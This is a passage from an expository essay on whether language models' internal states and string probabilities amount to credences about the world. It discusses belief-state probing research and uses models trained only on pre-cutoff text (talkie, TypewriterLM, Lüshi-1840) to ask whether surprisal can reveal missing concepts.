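Another process emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor has to retain it to work out the third. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between the correct beliefs, with an R² (the share of variation accounted for) of 0.95. They matched distances between next-token probabilities less well, with an R² of 0.31. The network represented differences that did not yet affect its next-token probabilities, so those probabilities alone would understate what it represents.

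Belief states can also leave out differences that exist in the world. Suppose we split the newspaper's "war" into war with ordinary shells and war with fission bombs, and the paper prints the same words with the same probabilities in both. Suppose also that both kinds of war end equally often. A reader with a credence of 0.74 in war could divide it between the two kinds as 0.73 and 0.01, or as 0.37 and 0.37, and would predict exactly the same text. In symbols, if hidden states s and s′ give every future text f the same probability, their contribution to the prediction is

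η(s) P(f | s) + η(s′) P(f | s′) = [η(s) + η(s′)] P(f | s)

so only the total credence matters. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, similarly group two histories together if and only if they give the same probabilities to all possible futures. Shai and colleagues expect transformers to learn beliefs over the states of the smallest process that generates the data, in which s and s′ are a single state. No belief over those states can tell the two kinds of war apart.

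Text about a fission bomb would soon differ from text about shells because it would mention the survivors' illness. But uranium could already sustain a chain reaction in 1930, and that fact had left almost no trace in what people wrote. Books and newspapers would have been practically the same if it were false, so training on them could not reward a model for telling the two possibilities apart. A model might still form a credence when asked, by combining distinctions that its training did reward, but the training text gives it little evidence about which answer is right.

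There is some evidence that networks store separate beliefs about separate factors. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports that a network trained on data produced jointly by several independent hidden factors represented each factor in its own, nearly orthogonal subspace of its activations. For five factors with three states each, storing a credence for every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas storing separate beliefs about each factor takes 5 × 2 = 10. Such a network could also compute a credence for a combination absent from its training data by multiplying its credences for the individual factors' states, but the result would be correct only if the factors were independent.

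The hidden state can also include who or what is producing the text. Ray, Riechers and Shai trained a transformer on sequences that each came from one of two processes, so it had to infer both which process was active and what state that process was in. A linear map recovered the correct beliefs with an R² of about 0.985. The R² for an untrained network was about 0.45, so a moderately good fit is weak evidence that training has produced a belief.

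Transformers also don't apply the updating rule exactly. The rule goes through the text one token at a time, but attention processes all earlier tokens in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that in small models trained on Mess3, attention starts from the average belief and adds a separate correction for each earlier token. This produces a different fractal from the one the rule produces, and a later part of the network reshapes it to nearly match.

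All these processes are much simpler than English. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states, and they note that a full belief state for natural language would not fit in a model's activations, so a real model would have to compress it. They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves the three-bit task without storing beliefs in a linear form, so a linear probe would miss them.

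### Searches in models of ordinary language

Nobody has a list of the hidden states behind ordinary language, so researchers can't directly compare a large model's beliefs with the correct ones. One way around this is to prompt the model with output from an artificial process. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 existing language models long sequences from 75 hidden Markov models. As the sequences grew, the models' predictions approached those of an observer who knew the process, but usually didn't match them exactly.

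Accurate predictions alone do not show how a model makes them. Dai and colleagues compared the 12 models with several known prediction methods, and no single method matched them in every setting. When they trained a one-layer transformer on a single process, it learned to apply fixed weights to the last few tokens, which requires no running belief about the hidden state. In the large models, they found relevant information in early layers that later layers bypassed. A probe can therefore find information that the model does not use to answer.

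In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, lists of random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model had inferred roughly the right average and spread. When the average suddenly changed from 300 to 700, the model's predicted average soon followed. Its predicted spread widened, as if it had become less certain, and took about 300 tokens to settle.

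The model's activity for different averages lay along a curve. When the researchers pushed the activity in a straight line from 300 towards 700, the model's predictions at the halfway point were far too spread out, but moving it along the curve largely avoided this. A probe that could distinguish 300 from 350 became less accurate on values further from that range. Researchers who look for a belief along a single direction may therefore find only part of it.

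Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, stopped a model after each sentence of a story and asked it to rate the story's happiness, sadness, fear and other emotions from 0 to 10. Probes could predict these ratings from the model's activity even when it had read the story but not the question. Emotions that were close together in the ratings were also close together in the activity, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation for genres was 0.89, while a set of arbitrary concepts showed no such clear structure. Adding a pattern for happiness to the activity changed the ratings in the expected direction.

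Bigelow and colleagues call the ratings beliefs, but they calculate each one as an average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the model's probabilities for them. A rating of 5 could come from a model that gives 5 a probability of 1 because it is certain that a story is moderately sad. It could also come from a model that gives 0 and 10 a probability of 0.5 each because it is uncertain whether the story is "not sad at all" or "extremely sad". The measure therefore mixes up the degree of sadness with uncertainty about it.

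Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief states without choosing in advance what they would be about. He or she grouped 16,384 autoencoder features from one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B and looked for groups whose combined activity filled a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Thirteen groups seemed promising. Such a shape can arise by accident, when each feature covers a different region, so Levinson tested whether a position in the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five groups passed at least one version of the test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did.

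That comparison is weaker than it looks, because if five of the 16 groups had passed purely by luck, there would still be a 29% chance that none of the three random groups was among them. In a further test, Levinson changed the activity and checked whether the text changed as expected. Only one group, which seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person, did well on both tests. It scored 0.419 for changing the text, compared with 0.358 for the best random group. The other groups mostly concerned grammar and style, and none tracked anything like whether a city had been bombed.

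Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, instead created a hidden variable for which the right answers were known. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while a program shifted its internal activity in one of eight unrelated directions. The program ordered the directions in a ring. From one token to the next, it usually kept the same direction but sometimes moved to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on the documents alone. A probe of the new model identified the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for random guessing. The probe's R² for the full belief over the eight directions was 0.49.

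Of two control students, the one that read text written without nudges had a low R². The other read text in which the direction could jump anywhere and reached 0.41, so most of the success in that result came from recognising the directions and only a little from knowing the ring. The student's activity still reflected the order of the ring, since the true order fitted it best out of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states on a ring. The even clearer ring in the first analysis was largely an effect of the model's memory of the previous direction.

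Jerpelea's experiment is good evidence for the translation view's claim that a model can track a state people have no word for. But the student could track the state only because the state left traces in its training text, and fission left none in the 1930 model's training text.

### Impossible and inconceivable events

If string probabilities were credences, they should not differ between two events that are equally certain not to happen. In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) tested people and language models on 70 everyday activities, each with endings that ranged from ordinary to senseless. One group of 149 people sorted the descriptions into categories, including "nonsense" for inconceivable events. Another group of 50 rated how likely the events were, using a slider scored from 0 to 100.

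| Category | Example | Mean rating of likelihood | How often people chose the intended category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | Baking a cake inside an oven | 92.2 | 96% |
| Improbable | Baking a cake inside an airfryer | 45.6 | 55% |
| Impossible | Baking a cake inside a freezer | 5.0 | 63% |
| Inconceivable | Baking a cake inside a sigh | 4.2 | 83% |

People usually distinguished the impossible from the inconceivable, but their likelihood ratings for the two did not differ significantly. Five neural language models assigned lower probabilities, on average, to inconceivable endings than to impossible ones. Word frequency can't explain this difference, because the inconceivable endings were more common in general text. A program that estimated probabilities from word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens did not separate the two categories.

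Hu and colleagues leave open whether people see the difference as one of degree or of kind. The unnumbered slider could hardly capture the difference between one in a million and one in a trillion, so people's credences might still differ. Even if they do, that would not explain what the models' probabilities for the inconceivable sentences could be credences in. The models gave a positive probability to a sentence about somebody baking a cake inside a sigh, but there is no obvious way the world could be that would make the sentence true. A positive string probability is therefore not enough for a credence.

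The study also gives some support for taking string probabilities seriously. The word-counting program failed, so the models had learned more than which words occur together. A model's probabilities might contain information about whether a description of a fission bomb makes sense to it, mixed with information about how likely such an event is and how people usually write.

### Credence in a wording or in a proposition

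A credence should stay the same when only the wording changes. Soru (2026), in *Semantic Bayesian World Models*, argues that when a system stores knowledge as associations between strings, "credences attach to phrasings rather than propositions". Soru's example is a home-security program that must decide whether somebody at the gate is a courier or a burglar. A language model would give the program a fluent answer, but the probability in that answer would change when someone rephrased the question.

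Soru also requires credences to respect implication. If A implies B, P(A) should be no greater than P(B). String probabilities break this rule. "A bomb destroyed the city" implies "the city burned or it did not burn", which must be true and so should have a credence of 1. But people rarely write such a sentence, so a model gives the string a very low probability.

The best reply is that the credence belongs to the hidden state, and the wording depends on that state and on the habits of writers:

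P(text) = Σ P(state) × P(text | state)

where the sum covers all the hidden states. Suppose a model's credence that a bomb destroyed the city is 0.3. If that is what happened, writers say "a bomb destroyed the city" with probability 0.02 and "the city was destroyed by a bomb" with probability 0.005, and otherwise they use neither sentence. The strings get probabilities of 0.006 and 0.0015, although the credence behind both is 0.3. Different string probabilities are therefore compatible with a single credence, as long as the network contains one.

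Soru accepts that this is an empirical question. A language model would refute the argument if its credences stayed coherent across paraphrases and translations and it correctly pooled evidence about all the cases that a general claim covers. Smolin and Wilder provide some evidence against the argument by showing that one number per case predicts many of a capable model's differently worded answers. However, they did not test translation, and their predictions were far from perfect. People's answers also change with wording, yet we don't conclude that people have no beliefs, so Soru's standard may be too strict for belief in general. It is still a reasonable standard for treating one particular answer as *the* model's credence.

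A related question is whether text alone can teach a learner which wordings mean the same. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) gave an idealised learner generous help by letting it ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. If every expression in a language always has the same value, as "2 + 6" does in arithmetic, the learner can succeed by going through all possible strings in a fixed order and representing each expression by the first string with the same value. Expressions with the same meaning then get the same representation.

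The method can fail when the value of an expression depends on its context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of simple programming languages in which the symbol M stands for a fixed number that may be infinite. The learner can test whether "n < M" has the same value as "True" for any n. Suppose M is infinite and the learner stops after a finite number of tests, the largest of them with n = 1,000. The results would be the same if M were 1,001, yet "1,001 < M" is true when M is infinite and false when M is 1,001. So no learner that stops after finitely many tests can interpret every language in the family correctly.

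Merrill and colleagues don't claim that this applies directly to English. The proof also requires perfect success on every language in the family, whereas a person or a model can have useful beliefs without being certain what every expression means. As with the merged states, two different worlds have produced the same text so far, and a learner with only that text has no evidence to choose between them.

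### Co-occurrence or the world

Even if a network has stable internal states behind its wordings, those states might be about text and not about the world. The most developed version of this objection uses teleosemantics, the theory that an internal state represents whatever it was selected to respond to. For example, a state in a frog's brain represents flies because snapping at flies kept the frog's ancestors alive. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) applies this theory to language models. Training on text selects features because they help to predict words, so the paper concludes that they represent statistics about which words occur together. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples or ratings, redirects the features towards the beliefs people express in texts and ratings.

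On this account, when the 1930 model encodes "a bomb destroyed the city", its internal state is about how such words are used in old newspapers. The same paper adds that a system may not need to represent the world to understand things, so its conclusion is less dismissive than it sounds.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, had already used theories of this kind to reach the opposite conclusion about some language models. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains their argument. When trainers reward a model for true answers, they select states that help it match the world, which gives those states a function that involves the world. A model might even acquire such a function from examples in a prompt, for the length of a conversation. Having contact with the world only through text is no great obstacle either, since people also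 know many of the things they talk about only from what others have said or written.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, replies that the connection belongs to the human raters and the model only inherits it. Teleosemantics is credible because it explains animals without language, which evolution selected for activities such as feeding and fleeing, whereas a language model is trained to produce suitable language. This is a fair objection to applying the theory unchanged, but it is weaker evidence about what models represent, because a theory designed for animals may be wrong about machines.

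Other theories of representation give more support to the view that language models represent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a model's activity can be true or false of the world, partly because it carries information about the world and partly because its structure matches the world's. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) cautions that matching structure is not enough, since structures can match by accident. The match must also help explain why the system succeeds at its task. In the Othello model, for instance, editing the internal representation of the board changed the predicted moves, so the model was using the match to make its predictions.

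Belief states make the contrast between learning which words occur together and learning about the world less sharp. In the newspaper example, the best way to predict the words was to track whether the country was at war, so a network can learn about a hidden cause by learning which words follow which. But the words would be the same if the hidden state were "the editor thinks there is a war". If the editor were never wrong, or if no error ever showed in print, nothing in the text would distinguish the two states, and the network could not have a belief about one as opposed to the other.

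Real text often separates what happened from what people thought had happened. Newspapers print corrections, historians describe false rumours, and novels follow characters who are mistaken. A model trained on enough of this text can predict it better by making the same distinction, at least on subjects where writers discovered their mistakes. The 1930 model had plenty of such material about wars and fires. It had almost none about whether heavy nuclei could split, because physicists recognised their mistake only after its training text ended.

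## Whether surprise reveals a missing concept

One could calculate the 1930 model's surprisal at every word of a news report from Hiroshima. But a model can lack a concept without its surprisal ever exceeding what its own probabilities imply, so researchers can't rely on unusually high surprisal to find the gaps in a model's ontology when they don't know in advance what to look for. Models trained only on old text show higher surprisal at later events, but it is hard to tell how much of the increase comes from missing concepts.

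### Entropy and divergence

Let p(x) be the true probability of an outcome x and q(x) the probability the model gives it. The model's surprisal at x is log₂(1/q(x)), and x occurs with probability p(x), so the model's average surprisal is

Σ p(x) log₂(1/q(x)) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)) + Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x))

The two sides are equal because 1/q(x) is 1/p(x) times p(x)/q(x), and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The first sum on the right is the entropy of the source, H(p), the average surprisal of a perfect predictor. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q), which de Blanc used to compare two models of a corridor. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities are all correct.

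Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and a model gives heads a probability of 0.6. The coin's entropy is 0.47 bits per toss and the model's divergence from the true probabilities adds 0.33, so the model's surprisal averages 0.80 bits. A model that gives the correct probability for a coin that lands heads 76% of the time also averages 0.80 bits. Average surprisal gives only the sum of entropy and divergence, so it cannot show whether the model is wrong or the coin is hard to predict.

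One can still compare the model's average surprisal with H(q), the average it would have if its own probabilities were correct. A large difference means that something is wrong with the model, but a missing concept need not produce any difference.

### A switch the model does not encode

Suppose a hidden switch moves to one of two positions at even odds before every toss of a coin. In one position the coin lands heads with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.1. A model that doesn't encode the switch gives heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss. This is the correct overall probability, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The model's expected surprisal is 1 bit per toss, and its actual surprisal is also 1 bit. The model is also calibrated, meaning the outcomes it gives a probability of 0.5 happen half the time.

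Someone who can see the switch averages only

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.47 bits

The missing concept therefore raises the model's average surprise by 0.53 bits per toss. But the record of heads and tails looks exactly like that of a fair coin, so more tosses would never reveal the switch.

Whether the 0.53 bits count as entropy or divergence depends on how one describes the source. If the description mentions only heads and tails, the model's probabilities are correct, and the whole bit is entropy. If the description includes the switch, the entropy is 0.47 bits and the remaining 0.53 are divergence, which is avoidable error. The model cannot detect this error because it lacks the concept of the switch, which the second description requires.

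### When a missing concept leaves a trace

The switch does create a detectable pattern if it stays in place for two tosses at a time. The two results then match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, whereas two tosses of a fair coin match half the time. A predictor that used the first toss to predict the second would average 0.68 bits of surprisal on the second. The model that always says 0.5 still gets exactly 1 bit per toss, since log₂(1/0.5) = 1 whichever side comes up. Its average surprisal therefore doesn't reveal the switch, and someone has to look for the pattern in the results to detect it.

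The arithmetic is the same if one switch controls two coins. A fission bomb resembles such a switch because it causes both a flash and an illness that appears weeks later. A model that treated these as unrelated would underestimate how often they occur together. Reports from many bombed cities would make the pattern obvious, but a report from a single city contains only one coincidence. Surprise cannot reveal a difference that never affects the text, such as the difference between two kinds of war that newspapers report in identical words.

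Surprisal can also rise if the world changes after training. Suppose the switch stayed in the first position throughout training, so the model gives heads a probability of 0.9. The switch then moves permanently to the second position. The table compares this case with others.

| Model's probability of heads | True probability of heads | Expected surprisal (bits per toss) | Actual surprisal (bits per toss) |
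|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.00 |

In the last row, the model gets more than six times the surprisal it expected. This shows that its probabilities are wrong, but not that it lacks a concept. A model that had the concept of the switch but believed the switch was still in the first position would get the same 3 bits. In the third row, the model's probabilities are also wrong, but it gets less surprisal than it expected because the coin is more predictable than they imply.

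### Learning without the true hypothesis

A learner who lacks the right concept can follow the rules of probability and still become almost certain of something false. Suppose somebody considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 20% of the time or 60% of the time, and gives each a credence of 0.5. In fact it lands heads 90% of the time. Each head triples the odds in favour of 60%, because 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each tail halves them, because 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. After nine heads and one tail, the odds are 3⁹ × 0.5, or about 9,800 to 1 in favour of 60%.

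In general, after n outcomes, conditionalisation gives each hypothesis a credence proportional to

(its initial credence) × 2^(−n × its average surprisal so far)

Over a long run, the average surprisal approaches H(p) + D(p‖q). The entropy H(p) is the same for every hypothesis, so the learner's credence concentrates on the one with the smallest divergence from the truth, as long as its initial credence was above zero. The statistician Robert Berk proved a general version of this result in 1966. If the true hypothesis is missing, the learner settles on the nearest one it has. In the example, the divergence is 0.33 bits for the 60% hypothesis and 1.65 bits for the 20% hypothesis.

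If two hypotheses are equally near the truth, the learner becomes very confident in one or the other but never settles on either. Suppose the coin is fair and the learner considers only 20% and 80% as the chance of heads. The odds in favour of 80% are 4 to the power of the number of heads minus the number of tails. After 100 tosses this difference is typically about 10 in one direction or the other, which gives odds of about a million to one for one of the hypotheses. Later tosses may make the learner equally confident of the other, so high confidence is no evidence that a mind has the right concept.

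Training a language model has a similar effect. The entropy of the training text does not depend on the model's weights, so adjusting the weights to lower the average surprisal also lowers the divergence. Training thus finds the closest approximation it can to the source of the old text. When asked about the flash and the illness, the 1930 model could likewise become confident in the radium explanation if that were the closest one it could represent.

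### Surprisal after the cutoff year

A cutoff-trained model is a language model that researchers train from scratch only on text written before a chosen year. Testing such a model is the closest thing to a direct experiment on missing concepts. Asking a modern model to pretend the year is 1930 is a poor substitute, because the prompt does not reliably remove what the model knows about later events (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026, *Time Machine Experiments*).

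To compare models, researchers usually measure surprisal in bits per byte:

bits per byte = total surprisal in bits / length of the text in bytes

A byte is a unit of computer storage, and an unaccented English letter takes up one. In the invented example from the beginning, the continuation "a single bomb" had a surprisal of 9 bits and is 13 bytes long, counting spaces, which gives 0.69 bits per byte. Bits per token would be misleading, because models split text into tokens differently. Kocur (2026) explains in *Wieszcz-XIX*, a project that trained models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918, that bytes solve this problem because only the probability of the whole string counts. A model that splits a word into four pieces and predicts each one well can therefore score the same as a model that has a single token for it.

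Levine and colleagues built talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931. They gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and averaged its surprisal, in bits per byte, for each decade. Surprisal rose for events after the cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

The plateau in surprisal is evidence against using it to count missing concepts. The world of 2005 surely required more new concepts than the world of 1955, so such a measure should have kept rising. Surprisal may have levelled off because summaries of historical events are mostly about wars, elections and famous people, which need new names but few new concepts.

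*A Language Model from 1913* introduces TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, and compares it and other cutoff-trained models with a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for the years 1700 to 2025. They put each event's description and year into a fixed template asking for the model's opinion of the event, then measured the surprisal of the description and year. For the cutoff-trained models, surprisal began to rise around the cutoff and reached a higher level afterwards. For Llama-3.1-8B, it stayed flat and even fell slightly for recent events, so recent events are not harder to predict for every model.

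Some of the increase may come from the dates. Text from before 1914 rarely uses "1964" as a year, so a model trained only on such text would give that number a low probability even if the event itself were unsurprising.

The same researchers also tested whether the models could recall events. They asked each model 1,744 questions, and another AI marked the answers by two standards. The strict standard required the correct year and correct information that was not in the question, while the relaxed standard did not require the year. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed each standard.

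| Model | Cutoff | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, before conversational training | 1930 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie, after conversational training | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, best version on strict marks | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

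The figures for later events are reassuringly low, but the models also failed to recall most of the earlier events. Conversational training raised talkie's strict score from 2.9% to 34.5%, probably by teaching the model to answer questions rather than by teaching it that much history. A model's failure to answer a question is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge, and even weaker evidence that it lacks the concepts.

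The most careful study of surprisal, Liu's *Lüshi-1840* (2026), uses Classical Chinese. Liu trained a model with 983 million parameters on 12,262 books selected as written before 1840, then tested it on a history of the Qing dynasty that scholars compiled between 1914 and 1927. The history covers 1645 to 1911 year by year, and is useful as a test because it describes events before and after the cutoff in much the same official style.

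Liu divided Lüshi-1840's bits per character by those of a modern model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same passages. The result was 0.96 for events up to 1820 and 1.33 for events after 1840, an increase by a factor of 1.38 (95% interval 1.33 to 1.44). When Liu replaced Lüshi-1840 with each of four other modern models, this factor was between 0.99 and 1.01. For Lüshi-1840, it was 1.40 in the chapters on 1736 to 1874, which a single compiler drafted, so a change of author does not explain the increase.

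### Other reasons for the increase

All of these models were probably trained on some text from after their cutoff dates. TypewriterLM's developers traced its knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to long-running serials, which the library catalogue had dated by their first year of publication. Levine and colleagues found that talkie could list laws Franklin Roosevelt signed after becoming president in 1933. Kocur estimates that later translations and other late works make up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the Polish training text, not counting any undetected post-cutoff text.

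Leaks should make later events less surprising, so they can't explain why surprisal rises. They matter more when a model appears to anticipate a later idea. They are also hard to detect. Liu's first corpus contained thousands of references to emperors who reigned after 1850, partly because a program had mistaken the surname of a writer who died in 1929 for the name of a sixth-century dynasty. Only one of Liu's tests exposed the problem. Given a list of Qing reign names up to the one current in 1840, the contaminated model ranked the first character of the next reign name as the most likely continuation, while the model trained on the corrected corpus ranked it 203rd. A rise in surprisal after the cutoff therefore does not show that the training text was clean.

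A model can show more surprise at later events because its training text contains fewer records of them. To test this, Liu trained three smaller models, each with 294 million parameters, on different selections of text.

| Training text | Surprisal after 1840 relative to surprisal up to 1820 |
|---|---|
| Books up to 1644 | 1.09 |
| Books up to 1840 | 1.33 |
| Books up to 1840, plus later court records and 113 later books | 1.16 |

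The extra text increased the training data by only 2.7% but removed about half of the rise. The two models with the later cutoffs had almost the same surprisal for every decade up to the 1810s and differed from the 1820s onwards, when the added court records begin. Liu had accidentally left the records for 1821 to 1861 out of an earlier build. That build's surprisal was 5 to 10% higher for the 1820s to 1850s and almost unchanged for every other decade.

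This is strong evidence that surprisal depends on which records a model was trained on, but weak evidence about concepts. An official's appointment in 1850 involves new names but no idea that a writer of 1830 would have lacked. The model trained on books up to 1644 had the smallest ratio of the three, although it presumably lacked at least as many concepts as the others. Its surprisal was already high for the events before 1820, so there was less room for a further rise. A small increase in surprisal at a given year therefore does not mean few concepts are missing.

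**Style and vocabulary.** Even for the period after 1840, which neither model had read about, the model with the 1644 cutoff had 17% higher surprisal than the model with the 1840 cutoff. Liu attributes this to the 1840 model's familiarity with official Qing prose.

The TypewriterLM team separated style from subject matter using HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a description of everyday life. Removing the questions that needed modern knowledge did not significantly change most models' accuracy. The team then had an AI rewrite the remaining questions in 1800s prose, so that "baking cookies", for example, became baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Both models presumably have the concept of baking, so the differences came from the wording.

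Style is less of a problem for the Wikipedia events, because modern writers described both the events of 1750 and those of 1950. But later events still involve more new names and words.

Yakura and colleagues conclude that no available model differs from a cutoff-trained model only in its cutoff. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design, on web pages. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the difference. Levine and colleagues suspect that differences in subject matter and errors in the scanned text explain some of the rest. In a separate experiment, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Liu's two models, trained with and without the later records, come closer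 to differing only in cutoff, but comparing them doesn't settle the question about concepts.

### New terms and old concepts

When a model is trained only on texts from before a certain date, its continuations of prompts about later things can be more informative than its average surprisal. In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on texts from 1800 to 1875 and prompted it with the names of later inventions. It continued a prompt about a computer with a description of a diseased lung, "enlarged and hypertrophied" and full of pus. It described an airplane as a useless device built in England, and it connected the internet with the sea.

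Grigorian and Yaghoobian call this "ontological repair", in which the model rebuilds an impossible concept out of the ones it has. In their account, the model went from "computer" to calculation, then to statistics, then to the vital statistics of births and deaths, and finally to diseased lungs. This is possible, but the output alone doesn't show that the model took this route. About 7% of its training documents were medical, and a model that couldn't interpret a word might produce a common type of text instead. If so, an invented word with no connection to calculation would sometimes lead to a diseased lung too. Evidence for the proposed route would have to come from the model's internal activity, such as a feature for calculation whose removal changed the answer.

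Lüshi-1840 gives a clearer example. In the mid-nineteenth century, Chinese writers called the train a "fire-wheel carriage". When Liu prompted the clean model with this term, it wrote that the carriage was named for its force of fire. The contaminated earlier model wrote that this was what people now call a train. The clean model relied on the meaning of a familiar part of the term, and its explanation of the name is roughly right. But nothing in the answer distinguishes a steam locomotive from a burning cart. Liu chose this example from a set of fourteen as an illustration, so it does not show how often the model answers this way.

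Kocur's largest model, with 349 million parameters, made similar substitutions when it continued sentences about later events. It dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896 and described a building that had collapsed and killed a crown prince. It wrote that Poland joined the European Union in 1669, as if the EU were a union between royal dynasties. It placed the heaviest fighting of the 1944 Warsaw Uprising in the city's uprising of 1830–31.

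These answers closely resemble those of a learner that settles on the nearest hypothesis it has. They also show how a missing concept can go unnoticed. If a model reads "union" as a dynastic union, a sentence about Poland joining one is ordinary. The model then represents a familiar but wrong state of the world, which may keep its surprisal low.

### Surprise at a sentence and surprise at a state

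A sentence's probability depends on writers' habits as well as on the state it describes. If writers use the sentence only when one particular state holds, its surprisal is the sum of two parts:

surprisal of the sentence = log₂(1/P(state)) + log₂(1/P(sentence | state))

Suppose one sentence plainly describes a state in which the model has a credence of 1/1,024. The state contributes 10 bits of surprisal, and the wording, which one writer in 16 would choose, contributes 4. Another sentence describes a state with a credence of 1/2, but in odd wording that has a probability of 1/8,192. There the state contributes 1 bit and the wording 13. Both sentences have a surprisal of 14 bits, although the model's credences in the two states are very different. If the model cannot represent a state at all, it has no credence to include in this sum, but a sentence describing the state still has a surprisal.

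Kocur's experiment shows how much the wording can matter. It used 14 terms that came into use after 1918 and 14 from the period, each in a sentence in an old-fashioned style. For the largest model, the later terms had a surprisal of 3.95 bits per byte and the period terms 0.89. For Bielik, a modern Polish model, the figures were 1.26 and 1.39. The Polish for "Second World War" had a surprisal of only 0.73 bits per byte for Kocur's model, because each of its words was ordinary in 1900. "NKWD", the Polish abbreviation for the Soviet secret police, had 8.17, even though a second world war would have been more momentous news for a reader in 1918.

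Kocur had used the same later terms to filter the training text, so the experiment risked being circular. But a second set of 14 later terms not used in the filtering, including the Polish words for penicillin, radar and laser, gave almost the same result, at 4.00 bits per byte. The models therefore do assign low probability to new words. Most of these words also name new things, however, so the experiment cannot show whether the models lack the concept or only the word for it.

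The same problem would arise with Hiroshima. "Nuclear fission" might have a high surprisal for the 1930 model and "a single bomb destroyed the city" a fairly low one, though both phrases can describe the same event. "Nuclear fission" would be surprising partly because "fission" mainly meant cell division at the time. The phrase about the bomb could be unsurprising because a reader in 1930 could imagine a very large ordinary bomb or a very small city. Neither surprisal value would show whether the model had represented a fission bomb.

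### Learning and discovering later ideas

A stricter test is whether a model trained only on text from before a certain date can use a later idea once it has seen examples. Levine and colleagues used a standard set of programming problems in Python, a language that dates from the 1990s, to test talkie and other models trained on old text. The prompts included a few working Python functions, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The models did much worse than similar models trained on web pages, but their scores improved slowly with model size. Every correct answer was either a single line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples.

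In talkie's best-known success, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may well be right, but ciphers and subtraction were familiar long before 1931, so the model could have applied an old concept in a new notation. The result shows that a model can do something useful with symbols absent from its training text, but not that it acquired the concept of a computer program.

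Discovering an idea without examples is harder. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it arrives at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether talkie can arrive at other ideas, including those in Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Turing's 1936 paper on computation.

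In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, the journalist 张 (2026) describes an early attempt by the independent researcher Michael Hla, who trained a model on text written before 1900. Hla gave the model descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and of the elevator thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. One of the model's outputs described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. The model did not develop the idea, and it failed in most other cases, often producing plausible phrases in the style of old physics books.

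One apt sentence among many failures could be luck, especially since Hla had already chosen the observations that turned out to matter. But the failures are weak evidence that the model couldn't represent light quanta. Nearly every physicist in 1900 also failed to think of them, yet many could follow Einstein's argument when he published it in 1905. Hla's model is also tiny by current standards, at 3.3 billion parameters. Success would be much more informative if nobody could trace it to leaked text. Leakage is a serious concern because 张 reports that talkie sometimes answers questions about the 1950s correctly.

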